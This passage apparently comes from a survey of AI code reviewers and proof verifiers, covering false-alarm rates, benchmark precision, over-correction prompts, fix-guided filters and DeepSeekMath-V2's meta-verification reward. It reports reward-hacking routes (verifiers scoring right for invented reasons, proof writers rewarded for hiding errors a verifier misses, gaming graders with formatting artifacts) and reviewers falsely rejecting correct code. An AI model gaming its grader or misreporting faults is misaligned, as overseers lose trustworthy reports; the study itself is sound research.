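The rule also values each comment separately, while engineers judge a reviewer partly on its past comments. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said that the first versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people were going to ignore it. A correct warning saves nothing if nobody reads it, so the cost of a false alarm should include the later warnings it causes people to skip. This effect is hard to estimate, but it is a good reason to set the threshold higher than the minutes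 alone would justify.

### Why a training grader can use a lower threshold

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks grade its attempts. Engineers don't read each complaint, so they spend almost no time checking. A false alarm lowers the reward for one correct attempt, whereas a missed bug rewards the model for writing it. If checking takes no time, a false alarm does as much harm as losing 5 minutes, and a missed bug does as much as losing 60, then the bug is worth flagging at any probability above 5/65, or about 8%.

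A training-time grader can also receive extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer this from an incomplete description, and Trębacz and colleagues attribute many false alarms to misread intentions.

OpenAI nevertheless warns that a model trained too heavily on an over-sensitive grader's scores may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. Scattered false alarms mostly add noise to the training signal. But if a grader penalises the same sound practice every time, the model learns to avoid it, and the harm from each false alarm is no longer small. OpenAI therefore treats grading for training and reviewing for engineers as separate tasks.

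### What authors did with the comments

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Within OpenAI, where it reviews every pull request, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex.

The volume shows that many people had switched the reviewer on. The 80% covers only comments that someone reacted to, and OpenAI doesn't report how many those were. Anthropic's comparable reviewer uses several agents to look for bugs and then checks their findings to filter out false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure also depends on engineers' reactions, because a wrong finding that an engineer ignores isn't counted as incorrect. Anthropic also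 uses counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to tune the reviewer, so engineers' misjudgements could affect later versions.

The 52.7% is more informative because changing code takes some effort. It still doesn't measure precision, since the code's author may act on a wrong comment. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues that AI reviewers sometimes make comments that "superficially" make sense but are senseless, and that people introduce problems by changing their code to match. Such a change counts as a success in OpenAI's figure.

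Even a reasonable review comment can lead to broken code. Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran its reviewer on 15 programming tasks whose solutions already passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues in 8 of them, mostly requests for more tests. An automated fixer then acted on the comments and broke one of the solutions by changing more than the comment asked for.

A change may also repair only part of the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that accepts a quantity of −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. The first repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In the paper's simulated revision histories, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault was still present. The histories were short artificial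 programs with partial repairs written into them, so the 73% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects.

The acceptance figure can also err in the other direction, because authors leave some correct comments for later or decide that they don't matter. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers had marked 54.8% of the Codex comments as resolved, close to OpenAI's own figure, although closing a discussion is a looser test than changing the code. The researchers then read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved:

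- in 114, the developer had accepted the comment;
- in 112, the developer explained that the design was intentional;
- in 67, the developer said that the comment was incorrect.

Almost a quarter of these apparent rejections were therefore acceptances. Cases where the design was intentional are harder to classify, because the reviewer may have described the code accurately and been wrong only about what the code's author intended.

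Codex's rate was lower than that of GitHub's Copilot (72.9%) or Cursor (67.2%), but that doesn't mean Codex is less accurate. Nearly 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while Copilot's included many suggestions about documentation and alternative approaches. An author can accept a harmless wording change without deciding whether the original was wrong.

### Precision against an answer key

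A benchmark with a list of known faults avoids relying on authors' reactions. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's review commands with an open-source reviewer, also called OpenCodeReview, developed at Alibaba. That reviewer uses general models with no special training as critics and is designed to control false alarms through the way it organises the review.

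Fixed rules first select the files to review and the kinds of problem to look for. A separate agent then reviews each file, using a small set of tools to read and search the rest of the repository. Finally, the same underlying model rechecks the comments using only the diff and deletes any that the diff directly contradicts.

Despite OpenAI's results with full repositories, Li and colleagues give the second check less information than the first. They argue that a model rechecking its work with the same material tends to confirm what it said before. The filter keeps any comment that depends on code outside the diff, because the first agent may have seen evidence for it. This protects correct comments about that code but also lets invented ones through.

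The benchmark contains 200 real pull requests and 1,505 review comments that engineers verified. Another language model decided whether a reviewer's comment matched one of the verified comments. The table shows two of the six models that Li and colleagues tried.

| Reviewer | Underlying model | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
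| Codex `/review` | GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude 4.6 Opus | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code `/code-review` | Claude 4.6 Opus | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |

Claude Code made about 30 comments per pull request and found more of the listed faults than any other tool, but an engineer would have had to read about 14 comments for each match. Codex made 1.3 comments per pull request, which fits OpenAI's decision to put precision first. With so few comments, it could have matched at most about 18% of the listed faults. Its precision was still lower than OpenCodeReview's with the same model, so in this test making few comments limited its recall without giving it higher precision.

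Li and colleagues credit the final filter with much of OpenCodeReview's precision, but they don't report a run without it. The fixed rules and limited tools could account for some of the difference.

With the times assumed in the hypothetical example, the average Codex comment, at 27.8% precision, would lose about 8 minutes, and the average OpenCodeReview comment with GPT-5.5 about 4. The true figures are probably better, because the list of faults may be incomplete, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and catching a severe bug saves far more than an hour. Codex's measured recall may also be lower because OpenAI intends it to leave out minor points. The comparison between reviewers is more reliable than the absolute numbers, none of which can be converted into the 52.7% or the 80% from OpenAI's deployment.

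### Bugs that produce no comment

If the reviewer misses a bug, there is no comment about it to accept, reject or rate. OpenAI's only evidence on missed bugs in deployment is indirect. Trębacz and colleagues write that fewer merged pull requests later need bug fixes, but give no figure. They also worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

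Missed bugs are a particular concern because the model reviewing the code may also have written it, and may have the same blind spots in both roles. OpenAI checks for this by comparing acceptance rates. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on people's pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. But a shared blind spot would mainly cause the reviewer to miss bugs, and acceptance rates cover only the comments it makes.

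A second OpenAI test did measure recall, but only on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier reviewer had missed. GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster when OpenAI reduced how much it could reason. These results raise some concern that the reviewer shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code, though the bugs in Codex's code may just be harder to find.

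Critic models can still miss errors when they have access to the repository. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the full code of Django, a Python web framework, and let them write and run their own tests. None had extra training for this task. Each model reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

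Even the best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and at low effort the same model accepted 67%. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. The reviewers were prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, which would tend to produce few false alarms and many missed errors.

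Some of the acceptances may have been defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. In most of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer objected to behaviour that Django's official fix shares.

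## Correct code rejected by models asked to explain and repair it

General models that are prompted to review code, with no extra training as critics, also report faults in correct code. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen of the University of Sydney measured this in two linked studies, in which a model reads a written requirement and a short Python function and decides whether the function meets the requirement. The studies are a useful comparison for CriticGPT and OpenAI's reviewer because they show that specialised training can't be the only source of excessive fault-finding.

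### Two studies and three prompts

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on correct code. In March 2026, they extended the test to buggy code, replaced the Claude model with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and added two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

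Both studies used more than 700 tasks from three public collections: HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known bugs. They used the collections' reference solutions as the correct code. The second study took its buggy versions from existing collections of broken code.

Each model judged the code under three prompts:

- answer YES or NO;
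- answer YES or NO, then explain why;
- answer YES or NO and, if the answer is NO, explain what is wrong and then supply corrected code.

In the first study, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it had to explain and repair. Jin and Chen describe a loss of roughly 20 to 40 percentage points from asking for both an explanation and a repair, but only GPT-4o lost that much, and neither of the other models lost more than 11 points.

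In the second study, the models rejected a larger share of correct functions with each addition to the prompt, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
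| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

Across the same three prompts, the share of buggy functions that the models missed fell from 11.5% to 8.7% and then 7.9%. The longer prompts mostly made the models stricter, and the drop in missed errors was small compared with the rise in false alarms. On HumanEval, the full prompt removed GPT-4o's four missed errors but added 77 false alarms.

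The exact rejection rates vary between studies. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

### Some of the rejected code was wrong

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the second study with six current models and checked its labels. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any function that loaded without an error passed. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so a single faulty reference solution could count as several false alarms.

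Farrag first removed the programs whose labels failed stronger tests. Of the remaining programs labelled correct, which included Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, 79 still gave wrong results on valid inputs. Models had often been right to reject them. One round of checking confirmed 39 cases, and in 29 of these a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and repair |
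|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same labels, so the drop between them must come from the newer models or other changes in the set-up. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. After the corrections, the longer prompt still produced more false alarms, by 2.2 points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2).

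The longer prompt also produces repairs that are useful to a developer. When the current models correctly rejected a buggy program, their repair passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

### Does asking for a repair make the model assume a defect?

Jin and Chen call the problem over-correction. They argue that requiring a model to justify its answer and then patch the code biases it towards assuming the code is faulty.

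The comparison between prompts supports this only in part. Adding the repair step raised false alarms for four of the five models in the second study, by 25 points for Mistral. But for GPT-4o, asking for an explanation added 27 points, and the repair step then added 14 or 15 more. Llama's false alarms rose by 27 points with the explanation and then fell with the repair. In Farrag's replication, the explanation also accounted for more of the increase than the repair did.

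The full prompt also differs from the shorter ones in listing two further steps after a NO and none after a YES, which might suggest that NO is the expected answer. Neither study included a prompt that asked for a repair without an explanation, and each used one wording per prompt, so their results can't isolate the effect of the repair request.

Models also reject correct code when the prompt forbids repairs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models correct and buggy hardware designs written in Verilog and told them to judge the code without writing or repairing any. Depending on the model, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

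All of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation or repair. A language model writes its output in sequence, so unless it reasons privately first, it has already written NO when it begins to explain or repair the code. Writing the explanation therefore can't have caused the false rejection, although the instruction to explain could have.

Mahmud tested the effect of the order of reason and verdict on three models that normally gave short answers. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the logic step by step after its verdict lowered accuracy by about a point. Doing both, with the tracing first, raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the reasoning too late to help, though they present their result as a surprising exception to the finding that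 step-by-step reasoning helps models.

The explanations were often vague. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false alarms and found that 48.2% claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% relied on an unstated requirement. Some of these objections were presumably sound, given the faulty labels, but a reader can't tell which without a way to check them.

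### Listing the obligations before the audit

The first remedy is a two-phase prompt that Jin and Chen based on the idea of a contract between a program and its users.

1. The model reads the requirement and lists what the code must do, including its inputs and outputs, edge cases and any constraints.
2. The model goes through the code and marks each obligation as satisfied or not satisfied. It then decides whether the code meets all the essential ones.

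For a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the list might include three requirements: the result must divide both numbers, no larger number may divide both, and the order of the inputs must not matter. An objection about speed or style then doesn't correspond to any requirement on the list. The prompt doesn't ask for a repair.

Across the three models and three collections, the average acceptance rate for correct code rose from 65.7% with the verdict-only prompt to 70.7%. GPT-4o improved from 52.4% to 72.0% on HumanEval but fell from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP, and Claude did slightly worse on QuixBugs. The average reached 76.5% with a related prompt, in which the model separately describes what the code should do and what it actually does, then compares the two.

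Jin and Chen attribute the improvement to dropping the repair step and directing the model's attention to the requirement, but the baseline had no repair step either. The two-phase prompt also moves the verdict to the end, and Mahmud's results suggest that this alone could produce a gain.

The cost in missed errors is unknown, because the first study contained no buggy code and the second didn't test the two-phase prompt.

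### Running the original and the repair

Jin and Chen's second remedy, a fix-guided filter, uses the model's own repair to test its claim that the code is faulty. If the code has the claimed fault, the original and repaired versions should behave differently.

1. The model rejects a function and supplies a repair. The filter leaves acceptances alone.
2. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs that stay within the written requirement.
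3. The filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on the extra inputs.
4. It keeps or reverses the rejection according to what happens.

| Original | Repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, because the repair was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the repair broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
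| Fails | Fails | Use only the collection's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

Take this correct function for the greatest common divisor, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

Suppose a critic claims that the function fails when the first number is smaller than the second, and its repair swaps the numbers in that case. A test such as `gcd(21, 35)` checks this claim. Dividing 21 by 35 leaves a remainder of 21, so the function swaps the numbers itself by calling `gcd(35, 21)` next. It then calls `gcd(21, 14)`, `gcd(14, 7)` and `gcd(7, 0)`, and correctly returns 7. The repaired version also returns 7. If the two versions agree on the other inputs as well, the filter reverses the rejection. Testing only `gcd(35, 21)` would not have refuted the claim,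 because the first number is already larger.

The buggy QuixBugs version of `gcd` calls `gcd(a % b, b)` in its last line. Farrag recounts that Claude Haiku 5.5 traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and pointed out that the next call repeats the same numbers, so the function never finishes. The original fails and the model's repair correctly returns 7, which confirms the fault.

The filter removed more than half of the false alarms in every collection, on average across the five models under the full prompt.

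| Collection | False alarms before | False alarms after | Missed errors before | Missed errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The average rise in missed errors looks small, but it includes two collections on which Gemini's missed errors fell. The filter can't cause a fall, because it only turns rejections into acceptances, so the figures before and after filtering probably don't cover exactly the same answers.

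The filter also used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have. But when Farrag reran it with only the examples printed in each requirement, almost every decision stayed the same. Most of the reversals came from comparing the two versions' outputs on the generated inputs.

With current models, though, the filter reversed only 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. False alarms fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, and missed errors rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. A major reason for the smaller gain was that many of the rejections were justified. In 82 cases the original and the repair gave different outputs, and the written requirement supported the repair in 57 of them and the original in 2. After Farrag excluded the programs shown to be defective, the filter reversed 30 of the remaining 58 rejections.

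Running code tests a critique only if it is the code being critiqued. OpenAI's production reviewer can run code, and in a side experiment Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent do so while judging HumanEval programs. Codex ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair, so it did not test whether the original had the fault. Codex rejected 18.2% of the correct programs.

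### When the tests are incomplete or wrong

The filter can accept a buggy program when the tests are too weak to expose the bug. Farrag found that 35 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs passed the tests released with the study. If a critic correctly rejects one of these programs but writes a repair that fails the tests, the filter accepts the buggy original because it passed.

A mistaken test can make a correct critique look wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. If a critic rejects this answer and correctly repairs the program to return 5, the repair fails the test, and the filter treats it as having broken a working program.

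Larger projects make good tests harder to obtain. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers of patches written by coding agents for real repositories in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. When given organised but unchecked notes on each patch, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. When it was also given the official test results, it rejected all of the defective patches and none of the acceptable ones. This second result is an upper limit, because the same tests determined which patches counted as acceptable.

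Without the official tests, Guo and colleagues had a model write new ones and kept only those that the unpatched code failed. When the patched code still failed such a test, the patch was defective 82% of the time, which made failure fairly good evidence of a fault. Only 30% of the patches that passed were acceptable, compared with 26% of all patches in the set, so a pass said almost nothing about whether a patch was correct. The filter relies on passed tests whenever it reverses a rejection, and its results on short functions may therefore not carry over to repositories.

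*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports the one trial on real pull requests, which used only a loose imitation of the filter. The results were discouraging. The imitation reduced mistaken comments from 2.14 to 1.92 per pull request, but recall fell from 58% to 54%. An ordinary second check by a language model did about as well.

Some critiques can't be tested by running code. A complaint that code is hard to maintain has no failing input, and a proof written in ordinary mathematical language has no output to compare, so a general model told to check proofs strictly can't test its objections this way. Acting on an untested objection is risky. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents finished a task correctly and then received a false accusation they couldn't check. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence, but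 the agents damaged it in up to 60% of runs.

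## DeepSeekMath-V2 and right scores given for invented reasons

A written proof can't be run like code, so checking a critic's objection means rereading the proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, makes this rereading part of the critic's training. DeepSeek first trained a verifier whose reward depended only on its scores, so it could get full reward even when its reasons were invented. The company then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check those reasons.

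DeepSeek wanted to use the verifier as a reward model for training another model to write proofs. Developers usually train models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. Models trained this way also judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious logical errors.

### A reward that depends only on the score

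The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had one of DeepSeek's general models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs on the same scale. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier with this reward:

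reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. On a proof that the expert scored 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for giving a score of 0, 0.5 for giving 0.5, and 0 for giving 1. The faults it describes don't affect the reward.

Suppose the problem is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even, and a proof sets n = 2k and concludes that n² = 4k² is even. The algebra is right, but it proves the converse, so an expert scores the proof 0. One verifier gives it 0 for the same reason. Another gives it 0 but wrongly claims that the error is in the algebra, because (2k)² should be 2k². Both verifiers earn the full reward because their scores match the expert's.

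The same reward does discourage invention on sound proofs, because a verifier that invents a fatal error and scores the proof 0 earns nothing. The weakness affects flawed proofs, where the verifier only has to guess that something is wrong, perhaps from the writing style, and can then give any reason.

### Adding a grade for the reasons

To close this gap, mathematicians graded a set of the first verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The team used these grades to train the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and predicts the grade. The verifier then went through further training with a third term in its reward:

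reward = format × score × meta-verification

Here "score" is the earlier term, 1 minus the distance from the expert's score. Under the meta-verifier's rules, an analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invented or wrongly explained, and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the reported faults are real or it reports none, but this drops to 0.5 if the analysis is inaccurately worded or its score doesn't fit the faults it lists.

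The table applies these rules to the made-up proof, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and the format is correct.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Old reward | Meta-verification | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real fault and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
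| Reports no fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a verifier detects a fatal error but can't locate it, it now gets a higher reward for giving only a score of 0 than for adding an invented reason.

The new reward may also make the verifier more lenient towards minor errors. Suppose it is confident that a proof deserves 0.5 but can't locate the error. If it accepts the proof, its reward is 0.5, because its score is off by half a point and it has named no fault for the meta-verifier to reject. If it gives the correct score and names a single suspected fault, its reward is 1 if the fault is real and 0 if not. Accepting the proof therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the suspected fault is less than 50% likely to be real. Under the old reward, the correct score earned 1 whether or not the fault was real.

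Multiplying the terms has another drawback. When the verifier's score is wrong by a full point, the reward is zero whatever the quality of its reasons, so the verifier learns nothing about its reasons from that example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *OmniVerifier-M1*, using verifiers that judge whether an image matches a prompt and mark the faulty region with a box. When they rewarded the verdict and the box separately instead of multiplying the rewards, scores on a benchmark of such judgements rose from 0.661 to 0.668 for one model and from 0.671 to 0.680 for another. These gains are small, and the separate version also trained on each faulty image twice.

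### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 measures

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the team added meta-verification, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. That accuracy is an average, so it could have stayed the same even if the verifier raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

Both quality figures came from the meta-verifier. Because the verifier was trained to get high grades from this same model, its average would have risen even if it had only learned which weak objections the meta-verifier accepts. A fairer test would have mathematicians grade new analyses written by the verifier as it was before and after the change. Shao and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the meta-verifier agrees with mathematicians.

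The figures also aren't rates of hallucinated faults. An analysis loses a full point if everything it reports is wrong, and half a point for a partial failure. An average of 0.85 therefore means the meta-verifier found something wrong with 15% to 30% of the analyses, and an average of 0.96 means 4% to 8%. Some of those analyses may have contained only a badly worded sentence or a score that didn't fit.

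Analyses that report no faults nearly always get full marks, so those that do report faults must average less than the overall figure. If half of the analyses reported no faults and all of these scored 1, the other half would have averaged 0.70 before the change and 0.92 after it.

Independent evidence is limited. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) uses the same three-part reward for verifiers of arguments, proofs and code, with a meta-verifier that checks each reported issue separately and discards those it judges invalid. Ball reports a large fall in hallucinated issues, but doesn't describe the test set, the sample size or how anyone decided which issues were real.

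### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting faults

After training the verifier, DeepSeek used its scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs. When the team asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

The team therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

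The verifier gives the proof score. The self-assessment term is a meta-verification grade for the writer's analysis, multiplied by 1 minus the distance between the writer's own score and the verifier's. The table shows some of the possible rewards.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Writer's analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reports no fault | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Reports the real fault | 0.62 |
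| 0.5 | 1 | Reports no fault | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | Reports the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Reports no fault | 0 |

Admitting a fault always earns the writer a higher reward than denying it, but fixing the fault first earns an even higher one. The writer's instructions are therefore to fix whatever it can before giving its final response.

This scheme, though, treats a self-assessment as honest if it agrees with the verifier. Suppose a proof contains a fatal error that the verifier misses, so the verifier scores it 1. The writer's reward is 1.00 if it calls the proof perfect, but 0.76 if it correctly reports the error and gives itself 0. Training therefore makes the writer less likely to report errors that the verifier misses.

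In each round of training, the writer starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and the next round's verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify. This passes the verifier's knowledge on to the writer, and probably its blind spots too.

### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first showed annotators several of the verifier's analyses to point them towards possible faults, and later automated the labelling entirely:

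1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model carries out m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If none of the reported faults holds up, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

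For example, suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Five analyses accept a proof, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0. If both zero-score analyses are valid, the label is 0. If only one is valid, the proof gets no automatic label. If none of the three critical analyses is valid, the label is 1.

This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, but they give no agreement rate and no values for n, m or k.

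Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier sometimes finds an error. If each independent analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, at least one of 16 will do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). If the verifier never recognises that type of error, more analyses don't help. The flawed proof is labelled 1, and the next verifier gets the full reward for scoring it 1 and nothing for scoring it 0. Once there are no human labels to correct the mistake, the next verifier can therefore be trained to repeat it.

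### Is checking a fault easier than finding one?

Automatic labelling assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. This is plausible for the made-up proof, since one line of algebra refutes the claim that (2k)² equals 2k². Other objections take more work to check, such as when a verifier reports that a step lacks justification. The checker then has to decide whether the step is obvious enough to leave unexplained, and may have to look for the missing argument.

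*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested a similar idea on people. The 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions, judged pairs of other people's answers, or judged pairs of those judgements, and chose a final answer in each role. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answering to 83% for judging answers and 91% for judging judgements.

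Much of this rise comes from seeing more people's work. Wen and colleagues compared the top level with a majority vote among first-level judgements that took about the same total effort. The vote reached 87% in mathematics, so the top level added four points. In the other four subjects, it added between zero and three points.

Language models gained much less from reviewing critiques, and sometimes lost accuracy. They also rarely recovered when both answers under review were wrong. In those cases, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 1.1% of the time on a set of harder questions. The tests used small models from 2024 with no special training as critics, so the result doesn't show that a trained meta-verifier would do as badly. DeepSeek's claim is also narrower, because its meta-verifier only has to judge whether a reported fault is real.

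That narrower task doesn't cover faults the verifier fails to report. DeepSeek instructs the meta-verifier to treat an analysis that found no faults as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. When an expert has scored the proof, the score term partly corrects for this, because a verifier that accepts a worthless proof gets no reward. But a verifier that reports only one of a proof's two fatal errors still gets the full reward.

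Other designs do check for missed errors. The second checker in *ScalePRM* (2025) must look for errors in the steps the first one called correct, but this means searching the solution again, so its task is no longer easier than the first checker's. Kong and colleagues give their meta-verifier an expert's notes on each proof. These let it notice faults the verifier missed, but a mathematician has to annotate every proof used in training.

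### Results graded by the verifier and by mathematicians

Some of DeepSeek's published results come from its own verifier and others from mathematicians.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 8 analyses | Higher average scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 32 analyses | Scores rose as the writer revised its proofs more times |
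| IMO 2025 | Mathematicians | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate competition | Mathematicians | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points |

The first two rows are weak evidence. DeepSeek's writer was trained to get high scores from this family of verifiers, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek. The rise with more revisions has the same problem, because the writer revised its proofs to remove the kinds of fault the verifier reports.

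The mathematicians' grades are much better evidence that the system can write correct proofs. They are weaker evidence of how reliable a single analysis is, because the competition results came from a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses.

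Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own work. This suggests that a unanimous verdict was fairly trustworthy on these 24 problems, but it doesn't show how many hallucinated faults the model raised.

Another comparison used IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems on which experts had given DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs 80.2% overall. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) regraded the same proofs with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and got 78.6%, with a wider gap on the harder half (57.7% against the experts' 61.9%). According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the grading model had been trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. Its average scores were slightly lower than the experts', so there is no sign that it favoured the related model's proofs,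 but graders with similar averages can still disagree about individual proofs.

### Reuse by other developers

Other developers have since used DeepSeekMath-V2 to train their own proof writers. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used it as the reward model for a much smaller model. They warn that such a reward is more vulnerable to "judge artifacts" than a check of the final answer. If a response contains stray formatting markers or severe repetition, their system sends the verifier a harmless substitute instead, so that the writer can't earn reward by disrupting the grading. This filter doesn't remove wrong proofs that are well written.

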